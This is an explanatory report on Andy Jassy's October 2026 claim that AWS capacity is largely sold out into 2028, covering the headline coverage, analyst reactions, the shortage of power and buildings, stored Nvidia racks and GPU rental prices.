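# How analysts and investors read Andy Jassy's October 2026 claim that AWS is sold out

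## What Jassy said and what "sold out" means

Amazon Web Services (AWS) is Amazon's cloud computing business. Customers rent machines in Amazon's data centres, instead of buying their own, to run websites, databases and, increasingly, AI models. AWS has the largest share of the cloud market, and Amazon is one of the hyperscalers, the few companies (the others are chiefly Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta) that run data centres at the largest scale. By July 2026 AWS's run rate (the latest quarter's revenue multiplied by four) had reached $169 billion.

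On Friday 23 October 2026, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz released a podcast episode in which Andy Jassy talked with Ben Horowitz, the firm's co-founder, and Erik Torenberg, one of its general partners. Jassy built AWS and has been chief executive of Amazon since succeeding Jeff Bezos in 2021, though some reports called him chief executive of AWS. On the firm's site, the page for a16z's *Ben Horowitz on Venture Capital and AI* (2026) lists the episode as "Amazon CEO Andy Jassy on the $220 Billion AI Buildout". Amazon was due to report its third-quarter results on 29 October, six days after the episode came out.

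Jassy said that AWS had sold its large blocks of capacity for 2026, most of them for 2027 and a good part of them for 2028. Investors and analysts drew very different conclusions, partly because they interpreted his words differently.

### The remark, year by year

Jassy made the remark when asked about overspending. According to 虎嗅网's *亚马逊CEO 深度访谈* (2026), an edited Chinese version of the conversation on the business site Huxiu, the interviewer asked how he could tell whether $220 billion in one year, or about $600 million a day, was too much. Jassy defended the spending by offering the bookings as proof that it was not too much.

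The best source for the English wording is The Information's *AWS Largely Sold Out Of Capacity Into 2028, Jassy Says*. Jassy said that 2026 "is obviously at this point sold out" and that 2027 is "largely sold out". He added that "we always leave a certain amount for on demand", and named two services that draw on this reserve: EC2, which customers use to rent servers, and Bedrock, which they use to run AI models from several companies. He then described 2027 again as "largely sold out all the big chunks" and said "a good chunk" of 2028 was gone.

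The phrase about big chunks narrows the claim to committed capacity, which is computing that customers contract for in advance, often for several years. A company that wants ten servers for an afternoon would instead rent on-demand capacity, by the hour or the second and without a prior contract. Jassy said AWS keeps some of that back every year. EconoTimes' *Amazon Says Large AWS Capacity Blocks Are Sold Out for 2026* (2026) reported that he also said Amazon would not take capacity away from existing AWS customers to give it to AI buyers. On-demand servers can still be hard to get, because the reserve can run out on a given day. InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold Out Through 2027, With On Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026) reported that engineers discussing the remark described trouble renting even ordinary EC2 machines, and similar trouble at other providers.

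"Largely" and "a good chunk" are less precise. Jassy gave no percentage for either, and "a good chunk" of 2028 could mean a quarter or more than half.

He also didn't say which capacity he was counting. In April Amazon said that it had added 3.9 gigawatts of power capacity in 2025 and expected to double its total by the end of 2027, so "2027" could mean the new capacity that opens that year or everything that will be running then. AI customers usually sign for five years, so a block that an AI lab takes in 2026 is still occupied in 2027 and 2028. If Jassy was counting everything in operation, part of the forward booking is contracts signed this year that will still be running. The narrower meaning fits the question better, since the interviewer had asked about new spending, but his words allow both.

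### What the headlines kept

Reuters reported the remark the same day in *Amazon cloud capacity sold out through 2027, CEO Jassy says*, which Collins (2026) posted on the site of the Texas radio station KSEV. The headline leaves out the word "largely", the large blocks and the on-demand reserve. But the story's first sentence includes "largely", and the full quotation appears further down, so anyone who read past the headline got the claim more or less intact.

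| Outlet | Period in the headline | "Largely" | Large blocks only | On-demand reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters, via Collins | through 2027 | dropped | dropped | dropped |
| The Information | into 2028 | kept | dropped | dropped |
| EconoTimes | 2026 | not needed | kept | dropped |
| InfoQ | through 2027 | kept | dropped | kept |

EconoTimes cautiously put only 2026 in its headline, the one year Jassy had not qualified with "largely", and moved the later years to the line below. InfoQ, writing in November for software engineers, came closest to what Jassy said. Its readers rent servers by the hour, so the on-demand reserve was more newsworthy for them than for shareholders. The Information's "into 2028" is accurate but easy to misread as "through 2028".

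Some outlets reported that 2028 was also nearly sold out, which Jassy had not claimed. On the Chinese finance site Wallstreetcn, *远期需求旺盛！亚马逊AWS今明年产能都已被抢空* (叶) had a headline to the effect that even 2028's computing power was almost gone, though its text mentioned the on-demand reserve and quoted Jassy correctly. The summary of a longer piece, *亚马逊CEO：AI业务年化收入超250亿美元* (叶), described AI capacity as basically sold out all the way to 2028. Both present a partly booked year as full, and 2028 is the most useful year for judging how long the demand will last.

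### How a company sells capacity that does not exist yet

Much of the capacity Jassy called sold is still under construction or not yet started. Amazon first buys land, secures an electricity supply and puts up the building. Jassy said on the podcast that Amazon has to spend this money about two years before the capacity is needed, and that a data centre lasts about thirty years. The servers and networking equipment come last. Amazon can order them a few months ahead, and they last five or six years. A customer can sign a contract at any point in this process, but AWS starts billing only when the machines are running. Jassy wrote in his April letter to shareholders that AWS starts billing customers for the use of a component six to 24 months after paying for it.

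These lead times make the three years quite different. In October 2026 Amazon could do little to change how many buildings it would have in 2027, because it had to start most of them in 2025. So if 2027 is sold out, spending more money cannot quickly fix the shortage. Amazon has to start building capacity for late 2028 about now. Customers who have already signed for that capacity are therefore committing at roughly the time construction starts, a year or more before Amazon needs to order most of the servers.

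Suppose a small cloud company plans to open a hall with 100 racks in January 2029. A rack is a cabinet of connected servers, in this case filled with Nvidia's AI chips and delivered as one unit. In October 2026, an AI lab signs a five-year contract for 80 of the racks at $4 million per rack per year. Those 80 racks are committed capacity, and the company keeps the other 20 for on-demand customers. Its chief executive can now truthfully say that the big blocks of capacity for 2029 are sold out, even though the hall hasn't been built.

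The contract is worth $1.6 billion (80 racks × $4 million × 5 years). All of it goes into the backlog, the value of signed contracts for services not yet delivered, and none of it is revenue yet. The company also has capital expenditure, or capex, which is spending on long-lived assets such as land, buildings, power equipment, chips and servers. In this example, the building costs $200 million, spread evenly over 2027 and 2028, and the racks cost $800 million, paid in late 2028. The company's older business brings in $300 million of cash a year. Free cash flow is the cash from operations minus the purchases of property and equipment. For simplicity, the table leaves out running costs and whatever the 20 on-demand racks earn.

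| $ million | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backlog at year's end | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,280 |
| Cash from operations | 300 | 300 | 300 | 620 |
| Capex | 0 | 100 | 900 | 0 |
| Free cash flow | 300 | 200 | −600 | 620 |

In 2028, the same contract fills this company's order book and causes it to lose cash fast. The company spends $1 billion on capex and receives $320 million a year from the lab, so its payback period, the time it takes to earn back that spending, is a little over three years. The five-year contract covers that period, provided that the lab pays to the end. If the electricity arrives six months late, the racks sit in storage and billing starts six months late, but the backlog does not change.

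Amazon's real accounts have the same structure at several hundred times the size. Its backlog was about $496 billion at the end of June, most of it for AWS, and its free cash flow over the previous twelve months was negative. But nobody can check Jassy's remark against the backlog because, as EconoTimes pointed out, the reported obligations don't break down capacity by year, and the timing of the revenue depends on how much customers use and when Amazon delivers.

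### What Jassy had said before

The $220 billion figure was three months old by the time of the podcast, and the argument behind it was older. In early February, as The Daily Upside recounted, Amazon said it expected to spend $200 billion in 2026. Shareholders wanted to know why, and Jassy gave most of his answer in his annual letter of 9 April. He wrote that Amazon was not spending such a sum "on a hunch", and that customers had already committed to a substantial portion of the AWS capex planned for 2026, much of which would start to earn money in 2027 and 2028. He cited OpenAI's commitment of over $100 billion and mentioned other deals that Amazon had signed but not announced, or was still negotiating.

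The same letter had made a similar claim about Amazon's chips before October. Trainium is Amazon's own AI chip, an alternative to Nvidia's. Jassy wrote that its second version had largely sold out and that the third, which had only begun shipping at the start of the year, was nearly fully subscribed. Customers had also reserved a significant share of the fourth, which was about 18 months from general availability. Two large customers had asked to buy all of AWS's 2026 capacity on Graviton, Amazon's general-purpose processor, he wrote, but Amazon had refused because other customers needed it too.

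CIO Dive, a trade publication for heads of corporate IT, summarised the letter as citing commitments for significant portions of upcoming capacity. That is close to the October claim, but in the letter Jassy measured the commitments against dollars of spending, not capacity. The Daily Upside wrote of his confidence, "Of course, he has to say that." That is fair, and it applies to the podcast too, because a chief executive spending at this rate has every reason to say that customers have already committed. But he also has to answer for what he tells shareholders, which limits how much he can exaggerate.

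On 30 July, presenting the second-quarter results, Jassy raised the spending plan to about $220 billion. Gerut's (2026) headline for Fortune, in *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*, noted that Amazon would still not have enough capacity to meet demand. Jassy expected the shortage to continue in 2027, and added that "the demand we already have for 2028 is striking," as quoted by Millward (2026) in *Amazon Q2 Earnings*.

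The $220 billion covers all of Amazon, including its warehouses, although most of the spending on technology infrastructure supports AWS. Millward reported that the additional $20 billion came from higher prices for memory and other components rather than extra orders, so Amazon was paying more for roughly what it had already planned to build. Amazon had spent $96.3 billion of the total by the end of June, according to EconoTimes, which left about $124 billion for the second half of the year.

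The October podcast added less to the July call than the headlines suggested. In July Jassy had talked about demand, which can include customers who have asked for capacity but signed nothing. In October he said "sold", a firmer word that he had not used about 2028 before. He also went through the years one at a time and, for the first time in these statements, separated the large blocks from the on-demand reserve. He gave no gigawatts, no dollar value for any year and no list of buyers. People who already believed the April letter had reason to be somewhat more confident about 2028, but doubters still had no figure that could settle the matter.

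### Four readings

Commentators have interpreted Jassy's remark, or the same facts discussed before or after it, using four accounts of the AI boom. The accounts differ mainly on who has bought the capacity and what happens if demand slows.

- Demand for AI computing will last, because customers would not sign for 2028 unless they expected to need the machines.
- AWS is short of electricity and finished buildings, so the scarce thing is powered compute, meaning chips that are installed, connected to electricity and able to do work, as opposed to chips that Amazon has merely bought.
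- The demand is real, but meeting it costs so much, so far ahead of the revenue, that shareholders may do badly out of it.
- The bookings are part of an AI bubble, in which AI investment and share prices exceed what AI revenue can ever justify, with help from circular financing, where a supplier invests in a customer that then spends the money on the supplier's products.

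## The view that the claim shows lasting demand

The most optimistic reading, and the one Jassy intended, is that Amazon is building to fill orders rather than gambling that buyers will turn up. Two early responses to the podcast, one German and one Chinese, took this view.

### The first responses

Jörg Meyer put this view most strongly in *Amazon* (2026), published on 26 October in Traderzeitung, a German daily for stock traders. In the headline, he credited Jassy with the "Gegenbeweis", or counter-evidence, to fear of an AI bubble. In the article, he kept Jassy's distinctions between the three years. He added that customers in the largest market for AI had barely started to buy, and that servers earn back their cost well before they wear out.

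Whether the bookings count as counter-evidence depends on which fear Meyer meant. Signed contracts are a good answer to people who worry that Amazon will build data centres and find no customers, but they do little to reassure those who worry that the customers will run out of money.

On 24 October Wallstreetcn's reporter 叶 (Ye Zhen) concluded from the bookings that businesses were still very willing to invest in cloud services and AI. Ye also argued that Amazon's ability to cut server orders at short notice eased the fear of overcapacity. But Jassy's remark is weak support for the point about businesses, because he didn't break down the bookings by type of customer. According to Collins, Jassy described demand from AI labs and ordinary companies together, and said that investing a lot more "wouldn't be a bad use of capital".

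By 28 October, some of the press was treating the shortage as fact. In *Amazon earnings preview*, on the Seattle technology site GeekWire, Bishop (2026) wrote that AWS had more demand than it could supply and that investors now wanted to know what Amazon would spend in 2027.

### From bookings to growth

The argument behind these responses is roughly that customers sign before Amazon builds, so Amazon can bill them almost as soon as the machines start running. On this view, Amazon's growth now depends on how fast it can install machines rather than how fast it can find buyers. Amazon knows roughly how much it will install over the next two years, so it can also estimate much of its future revenue.

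Jassy supplied most of the evidence for this view on the third-quarter earnings call of 29 October. AWS was installing an AI chip "about every 14 seconds", as quoted in MarketWatch's *Amazon's stock drops* (2026), which is about 6,200 chips a day, or 2.25 million a year. He also said customers were taking the capacity almost as soon as it was installed, according to the translated transcript published by 鲍 in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*.

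Prices are a better test than speed, because a company with spare machines would normally have to discount the old ones. Jassy said on the same call that short-term capacity on the previous generation of Trainium was selling for more than in the first half of the year. Orders for the previous generation of Graviton had doubled in a quarter, even though a newer version was available. These are Amazon's own claims, but the engineers in InfoQ's report, who had no reason to favor the company, described trouble renting even ordinary servers.

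The building plan also fits the argument. According to Gerut, AWS was still on pace in July to double its power capacity in the two years to the end of 2027, which means growth of about 41% a year. If revenue per unit of power stays the same and buyers keep taking everything Amazon installs, revenue should grow at about the same rate.

Martin Casado, a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, had made a historical version of the argument in August. During the 1990s internet boom, telecoms companies laid huge amounts of optical fibre that nobody used, known as dark fibre. Casado said that much of that fibre was speculative, while buyers now pay for practically every AI chip before it is made, as reported by 董 in *顶尖风投a16z：顶尖人才涌向AI基建*. The difference is real, but a chip that someone has paid for can still end up underused, and the buyer then bears the loss instead of the builder.

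### Results and forecasts

The best evidence for this view came in the results of 29 October. AWS revenue rose 39.3% from a year earlier to $46.0 billion. Growth sped up for the sixth quarter in a row and was the fastest in almost five years.

| AWS, as reported | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $42.23 billion | $45.98 billion |
| Growth on a year earlier | 36.7% | 39.3% |
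| Revenue added since the previous quarter | over $4.6 billion | $3.75 billion |
| Run rate | $169 billion | $184 billion |

The third row looks weaker than the second because AWS added less revenue in the third quarter than in the second, even though annual growth sped up. If supply is limiting revenue, Amazon may have brought fewer machines into service between July and September. Weaker demand would have the same effect, so revenue alone can't show which was the cause. Even so, the third quarter's growth of 8.9%, repeated for four quarters, would compound to a little over 40% a year.

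Amazon's operating income, which includes its shops and advertising business, also grew, by 61% to $28.1 billion. Jassy didn't give the profit margin on AI, but he said it was improving much faster than the ordinary cloud business's margin had at a similar stage, despite higher memory prices and heavy depreciation on new equipment.

Jassy's other claims were all forecasts. He expected AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, and to pass $1 trillion in annual revenue within five to ten years. In July he had said AWS had the potential to reach $1 trillion, but gave no date.

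Two years of 40% growth would take the current run rate from $184 billion to about $361 billion. Reaching a trillion dollars would take growth of about 40% a year over five years but only about 18% a year over ten, so that forecast is much looser than it sounds. Jassy's forecasts for 2027 and 2028 could be proved wrong soonest, but they are also the ones that the bookings support most directly.

### What the bank analysts made of it

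Analysts who rate shares for banks and brokers were mostly positive about AWS, but they relied more on growth figures and forecasts than on the podcast.

KeyBanc argued against the fear of overbuilding on 16 July, three months before Jassy's remark. Benzinga (2026) reported that KeyBanc's analysts accepted lower profit margins in the near term in exchange for making AWS a main supplier of scarce AI computing. They set a price target (an estimate of what a share should be worth) of $335 and expected AWS to grow by 31% in both 2026 and 2027. AWS has grown faster than that in both quarters it has reported since.

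UBS's Stephen Ju raised his Amazon price target from $318 to $348 on 26 October, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Shares Get $348 UBS Target Ahead of Quarterly Results* (2026). The increase came three days after the podcast but also three days before the results, when analysts routinely update their estimates, so the timing is weak evidence that Jassy's remark persuaded him.

Jeffrey Favuzza, who works on the trading desk at Jefferies, called the outlook for AWS "a bright spot" on 29 October and pointed out that cloud companies almost never give forecasts for several years ahead. He thought growth could exceed 40%, especially if Amazon counts the Trainium chips it plans to sell outside AWS from late 2027. His colleague Brent Thill, writing about the same results that day, called them mostly weak. He noted that AWS had beaten the published consensus of 38% growth but missed the 40% or more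 that large investors hoped for.

On 7 December, TD Cowen's John Blackledge named Amazon his first choice among large internet companies for 2027 and raised his target from $340 to $360, according to 金融界's *AWS营收增速有望突破40%* (2026). He expected AWS to grow by slightly more than 40% in 2027. Jassy had published a similar forecast five weeks earlier, so Blackledge's note is not a fully independent check.

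Jadeja (2026), in *Amazon Has 59 Buy Ratings and Not a Single Sell*, counted analysts' recommendations on 26 November. When no analyst recommends selling, readers learn very little about the evidence from one more "buy". The share price suggests that investors were harder to convince. The UBS and TD Cowen reports imply that it rose only from about $250 in late October to about $255 in early December.

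### The interests of the people speaking

Others on the podcast also had an interest in Jassy's claim, and nobody there stood to gain from hearing that Amazon was spending too much. Andreessen Horowitz had launched a fund for AI infrastructure in August, and Ben Horowitz predicted at the time that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that AI models read and write, might grow by nearly 1,000% a year.

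This is a good reason to discount the adjectives but a weaker reason to discount the revenue, which Amazon has to report to regulators and which rose as Jassy's account would predict. Competitors' revenue also supports his account. In the second quarter, Microsoft's Azure grew by 43% and Google Cloud by 82%, according to a comparison by the venture capitalist Tunguz. AWS grew more slowly than either, so the boom Jassy described was not unique to his company. But the same few AI labs buy from all three companies, so the three growth rates are not independent evidence.

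A harder objection is that a contract is based on what the buyer expects to need, and the buyer may be wrong. Suppose an AI lab reserves machines for 2028 because it expects three times as many users as today, but it gets only twice as many. AWS still bills for the full amount, so its revenue looks just as good even though a third of the lab's machines sit idle. A shortage can make this worse, because customers who fear being shut out have a reason to reserve more than they need.

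Usage figures are more informative here than bookings. Bedrock mostly charges customers for the work that models do, and Jassy said on the October call that the number of tokens it handled had grown nearly 17-fold in a year. Fortune 500 companies were spending nearly seven times as much on it as a year before. He also said that inference, running a trained model to answer requests, now brings in more than half of AWS's AI revenue, and that most of the rest comes from training new models.

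So customers are certainly using the machines, but the figures are hard to interpret because Jassy gave multiples without the dollar amounts. A sevenfold increase from a small base may still be a small amount. Inference also includes labs renting AWS servers to run chatbots for the public, which doesn't show that ordinary companies have started to depend on AI.

AI is still a modest part of AWS. Jassy said on the podcast that AWS's AI business had a run rate of over $25 billion, which is about a seventh of AWS's total if the true figure is close to $25 billion. AWS's overall run rate grew by about $52 billion in the year to September, so ordinary computing may account for half the growth or more. AI and ordinary computing are hard to separate, because AI agents do much of their work on ordinary processors. Still, these figures suggest that the growth is somewhat broader than a few labs buying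 chips.

### The barbell

For demand to last, ordinary companies will eventually have to use AI much more than they do now. Jassy describes the current market as a barbell, with demand concentrated at both ends. At one end, a few AI labs use "gobs and gobs of compute", as he said on the July earnings call. At the other, companies use AI for limited jobs that save money, such as answering customer service enquiries or detecting fraud.

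The middle part consists of what he calls production workloads, the software that companies run every day to take orders, settle insurance claims or manage stock. Most of this software makes little or no use of AI models yet. Jassy expects this part to become the largest of the three. He thinks AWS will win much of it because companies want to run models close to their data, and much of that data is already on AWS.

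On the podcast, Jassy predicted that many business applications would make deep use of inference in five to seven years. The two Chinese versions of the conversation differ on how many. In 虎嗅网's version, it is a good many, if not most, while in the longer piece by 叶 it is almost all. Jassy thinks inference is still about ten times too expensive for companies to rewrite software that already works, and this is his main reason for developing Trainium.

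Suppose an insurer could save $4 million a year by adding an AI model to its claims system, but inference would cost $10 million. The insurer wouldn't add the model. At a tenth of the price, inference would cost $1 million, so the project would make sense and AWS would gain a new customer. But existing customers would also pay a tenth as much for the same work, so total use would have to grow more than tenfold for spending on inference to rise. Bedrock's 17-fold growth shows that use can grow that fast in a year, although such growth gets harder from a larger base.

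In July, Jassy was more cautious than some of the people who quote him, saying he didn't know whether the middle would follow "the same wildly steep trajectory" as the labs. Tunguz considered this the central uncertainty in the trillion-dollar forecast, more important than how Amazon would finance the construction.

Current bookings can't show whether demand will last, because most ordinary companies haven't started buying. On Jassy's timetable, they would arrive five to seven years after the podcast, between 2031 and 2033. Five-year contracts that start between 2026 and 2028 will end over the same period, so if ordinary companies are late, AWS will need the AI labs to renew.

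## The view that the claim shows a shortage of power and buildings

Jassy's remark could reflect high demand, limited supply or both. Commentators who emphasise supply argue that AWS would sell much more if it could get electricity and finished buildings sooner. Most of them were not responding to the podcast. Their main evidence is a report by Eugene Kim of Business Insider, published around 20 October, about three days before the episode.

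### Racks waiting for electricity

Kim had obtained internal Amazon emails from August and a recording of an AWS staff meeting in September. According to *Amazon's $5 billion Nvidia AI servers sit idle in warehouses* (Sunil, 2026), AWS expected to receive about $5 billion worth of Nvidia's GB300 racks in August, and one email projected another $3 billion worth every month "for the foreseeable future". These racks contain Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI work). Some AWS sites had space for more racks but too little power to switch them on, so Amazon was putting finished racks in warehouses.

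Amazon's name for the new procedure is Early Rack Receipt. Previously, AWS took ownership of a rack only once it reached the data centre, as TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) explained, and suppliers bore the cost of racks in transit. The new procedure works like this:

1. A supplier finishes a rack, and AWS takes ownership and pays for it before it reaches a data centre.
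2. AWS moves the rack to a warehouse, usually near the site that will use it.
3. The rack waits there until the site has enough electricity.
4. AWS installs the rack and switches it on, and customers start to use it and pay for it.

Between the first step and the last, Amazon owns more chips but has no more powered compute to sell.

Prasad Kalyanaraman, who runs AWS's infrastructure, prefers to spend capital as late as possible, according to 龙玥 in *媒体爆料：连亚马逊云都“缺电”* on Wallstreetcn. Amazon nevertheless accepted earlier payment under Early Rack Receipt because suppliers might otherwise sell the scarce hardware to someone else, according to SecurityDog (2026) in *Amazon lagert Nvidia-Racks zwischen, was bremst die Rechenzentren?* on a German technology site. That only makes sense if Amazon is more worried about losing the racks than about leaving them idle for a while.

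An Amazon spokesperson replied that the company regularly keeps finished hardware near its sites, calling this "best business practice", and denied that Amazon as a whole lacked a plan for installing the racks. Kim's evidence covered only one AWS team, which the email described as having no "clear forecasted path" for getting racks into data centres. In 龙玥's account, the spokesperson said that the hardware waits near the site until the power is ready, which more or less concedes that power is a constraint.

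Although the sums are large, they represent a modest delay. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said on 21 October that a gigawatt of AI infrastructure costs about $50 billion, as quoted in Cape Fear Advisors' *Adding It Up* (2026). If racks make up two-thirds of that cost, the $11 billion worth that Amazon expected from August to October would need about 330 megawatts. AWS added 3.9 gigawatts in 2025, an average of 325 megawatts a month. So even if Amazon had switched on none of those racks by the end of October, they would represent only about one month's growth. The true shortage is probably larger, because this estimate leaves out racks that Amazon never ordered because it had nowhere to put them.

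TechSpot and others call the stored chips "dark GPUs". The name recalls the dark fibre of the 1990s, although these racks probably had customers and lacked only electricity. Sceptics, however, see the stored chips as a sign of a bubble.

### Why the power and buildings are late

At the September meeting, Kalyanaraman recalled a 2023 promise to Jassy that AWS would be out of its capacity shortage before 2027. He now expects demand to exceed supply in 2027 as well. This is better evidence than most of Amazon's public statements, because he was admitting a missed target to colleagues rather than trying to impress investors. But AWS could have missed the target by building too slowly or by getting more orders than it planned for, and the promise alone doesn't show which happened.

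He gave West Texas as an example of slow building. Amazon could not find enough electricians and plumbers there, so it was paying to house construction workers for the two or three years until the project was finished. Voltgrid News' *Data Center Labor Shortage* (2026), citing CNBC, described electricians leaving Abilene, Texas, for sites that paid at least triple. Higher wages mostly move electricians from one project to another, because training new ones takes years. Voltgrid News also warned that the popular figure of 349,000 more workers needed in 2026 covers all construction in the United States, not just data centres.

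Amazon can also lose electricity it has already secured if construction runs late. According to 龙玥, AWS has an internal dashboard called "Secured Power at Risk" that tracks congested transmission lines, demands to cut consumption, and "use it or lose it" clauses. Under these clauses, Amazon may lose grid capacity that a utility has reserved for a project if the project misses a milestone, for example because of a shortage of electricians.

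The research firm Bernstein thought that some waste of this kind was hard to avoid. Power permits, cooling, electrical equipment, construction and computer hardware are rarely ready at the same time. A data centre can open only when the last of them is ready, so anything that arrives earlier has to wait. On this view, the stored racks are partly an ordinary problem of large projects, and their high price makes it more noticeable.

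The scale of Amazon's plans makes delays more likely. The research firm Cleanview counted 44 gigawatts of Amazon data-centre capacity in development in 16 American states, more than three times the 13.9 gigawatts already operating. Amazon's operating capacity was 69% larger than Microsoft's and about twice Google's or Meta's, so a failure to build does not explain AWS's shortage. But the 44 gigawatts is a weak guide to future supply, because projects in development can be years from opening and some will never open.

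One response is to avoid the public grid. Amazon is backing a 35-turbine, 7.65-gigawatt gas power station in Pecos County, West Texas, that would directly supply a nearby AWS data centre, according to ServerNews' *ИИ ЦОД AWS запитают от исполинской 7,65-ГВт газовой электростанции GW Ranch* (2026). The plant's capacity is equivalent to more than half of the operating capacity in Cleanview's count. But the plant also needs builders and electricians, whom Amazon already struggles to find in the region.

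Computer memory is also scarce, but so far the shortage has mainly raised costs, as with the $20 billion that Amazon added to its spending plan in July. Amazon can get more memory by paying more, but it can't get a grid connection by next month at any price. Memory could still become the tighter limit if power supply grew faster than memory production.

Jassy was already saying in mid-2025 that customers used capacity as fast as AWS installed it, and that energy and supply were constraints, according to Constellation Research's *AWS' AI strategy*. After Amazon's earnings call in July 2026, RBN Energy named securing electricity as a key challenge for all the hyperscalers.

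### Why rents rose while chips sat in storage

The rent for a chip can rise even with billions of dollars' worth of chips in warehouses, because customers can rent only the chips that are switched on. Suppose cloud companies own 1,000 chips and have electricity for 900. If they buy another 100 chips but get no more electricity, customers can still rent only 900, so any growth in demand pushes up the rent.

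In a note on 16 October, a week before the podcast, Rich Privorotsky, who heads a trading desk at Goldman Sachs, wrote that too much capital was chasing too little powered compute. He said that chips that should have lost value quickly had kept it, and that even the A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020, still earned a respectable rent. He thought the scarcity was undeniable and good for anyone who already had working capacity. But he expected investors to keep repricing the sector, sometimes violently, and thought this could become a risk to the whole financial system.

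龙玥 illustrated the point with an index from the data company Silicon Data, which tracks the on-demand rental price of Nvidia's B200, another Blackwell chip. The index rose from $4.29 an hour in January to $6.01 in October, or about 40%. But it had already reached a record $6.11 in March, five months before Amazon's emails about Early Rack Receipt. Amazon's stored racks can't have caused that earlier rise, though a wider shortage of power might have. The index also excludes the hyperscalers, so it doesn't measure what AWS charges.

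Rents have mostly gone up since. Сизов (2026), in *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article, reported early-December prices from two other trackers, Ornn and the research firm SemiAnalysis. Nebius, a cloud company that specialises in AI chips, also raised its prices by about 20% on average from 1 October, according to 赵's *GPU云服务掀涨价潮*, which took its detailed figures from screenshots users shared on X.

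| Price of a B200 per hour | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Data, on-demand index | $4.29 (January) | $6.01 (October) | +40% |
| Nebius, list price | $7.15 (September) | $8.50 (October) | +19% |
| SemiAnalysis, index | $5.52 (September) | $6.62 (December) | +20% |
| Ornn, index | $6.38 (September) | $8.92 (December) | +40% |

The two December prices differ by about a third for the same chip, so none of these figures is precise. This market has no central exchange, and SemiAnalysis builds its index by surveying buyers and sellers, according to its *The Great GPU Shortage*. The direction of prices is more reliable than their level, because all four sources agree on it.

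Signs of the opposite appeared in late November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of servers, and its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cited brokers who said that some AI startups were quietly trying to rent out machines they had committed to. Parekh (2026) reported in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* that SpaceX, which rents out chips from its own data centres, had cut its price for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11. Parekh also reported that Anthropic had handed back chips and that American restrictions on Chinese customers were freeing up others.

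Sizov's sources had looked for a fall in demand and found little. Ornn saw one small dip in on-demand rents when the restrictions began, and Silicon Data's head of research saw no effect on demand. The head of General Compute, a small cloud company, guessed that about one gigawatt might return to the market, too little for a glut. SpaceX's new price also remains above both December indexes, if it too is an hourly price per chip. So some sellers probably had a surplus, but one too small to end the shortage.

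Prices have risen less for longer contracts, which suggests that renters expect the shortage to ease. Silicon Data's B200 spot rent was 28% higher in November than in May, according to 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. The price of a 12-month contract had risen by 22%, and that of a 24-month contract, which covers computing in 2027 and 2028, by 14%.

Cape Fear Advisors found a much bigger gap for contracts of five years or more, which are priced at between a quarter and just under half of the short-term rate per megawatt. Part of that gap is expected, because a chip is worth less in its fifth year than in its first, and a customer who commits for longer can demand a discount. High spot rents are good evidence that computing is scarce today, but they overstate what AWS will earn from the capacity Jassy said was sold, because AWS sells its big blocks mostly on long contracts.

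GPU rents are also a poor measure of the price of AI output. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, noted that GPU rents and token prices had moved in opposite directions during 2026. This can happen if each chip produces more tokens than before. The shortage is of machines that are switched on, and it has not made AI output more expensive.

### What customers reported

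Customers who want only a few servers may still have trouble getting them, despite Jassy's on-demand reserve. The engineers in InfoQ's report had trouble renting EC2 servers. DCD's *AWS capacity "largely" sold out in 2027, Amazon CEO claims* gave the opposite impression with a subheading that excluded EC2 from the claim.

If AWS has no free servers of the type an on-demand customer requests in a particular location, the request fails, and the customer has to wait, choose another type or try elsewhere. Companies that start servers only at busy times are especially exposed, because they discover the shortage just when they need the machines.

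Ordinary servers don't use Nvidia's AI chips, so a shortage of those chips can't directly explain these failures. But AI servers and ordinary ones share buildings, electricity and memory, which fits the view that physical supply is the problem. Demand could be responsible too, since AI agents use ordinary servers as well.

These reports are anecdotes, and people who can't get a server have more reason to complain online than people who can. A discussion among engineers can't show how often requests fail or whether they fail more often than a year ago. AWS could settle this by publishing the share of on-demand requests it turns down.

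The same engineers described similar limits at other providers, for which the evidence is somewhat better. In spring 2026 SemiAnalysis, which helps AI labs find GPUs to rent, wrote that renting a cluster was "like trying to buy drugs". 赵 cited an investor's account of Nebius's management saying that customers had already booked capacity for the first half of 2028, in some cases tens of thousands of GPUs at a time. When Nebius auctioned some Blackwell capacity, buyers paid 15% to 20% more than its previous highest price. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2025 that his biggest problem was power rather than a surplus of computing, and that Microsoft might have chips in stock that it couldn't plug in.

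Microsoft and Nebius have similar shortages, which suggests that the whole industry is running into the same limits. Bad planning at Amazon would be a plausible explanation if AWS alone were sold out.

### How much of the shortage comes from supply

A shortage requires both strong demand and slow supply. AWS's revenue could hardly have grown by 39% in a year if demand had been flat. If Amazon could open data centres as quickly as customers signed contracts, the racks would not be in warehouses and capacity for 2027 would not be largely sold out in October 2026.

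AWS's supply has been growing faster. In October 2025, Jassy said its power capacity had doubled since 2022, according to CRN's *Amazon CEO Explains Layoffs, Buying ‘A Lot Of Nvidia,’ AI Chip Innovation*. That is growth of 26% a year over about three years. The current plan to double capacity again by the end of 2027 requires about 41% a year.

Orders have grown much faster. AWS's backlog rose about 154%, from $195 billion in June 2025 (Constellation Research) to $496 billion a year later (Chen, 2026, *AWS backlog reaches US$496 billion; Amazon to double power capacity by end-2027*). Even without OpenAI's commitment of over $100 billion, the backlog would have roughly doubled.

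The backlog exaggerates the difference because it counts dollars over a contract's full term. A customer who signs for six years instead of three adds twice as much to the backlog without using any more machines. Customers also sign earlier and for longer when they fear a shortage, so slow supply causes some of the backlog's growth.

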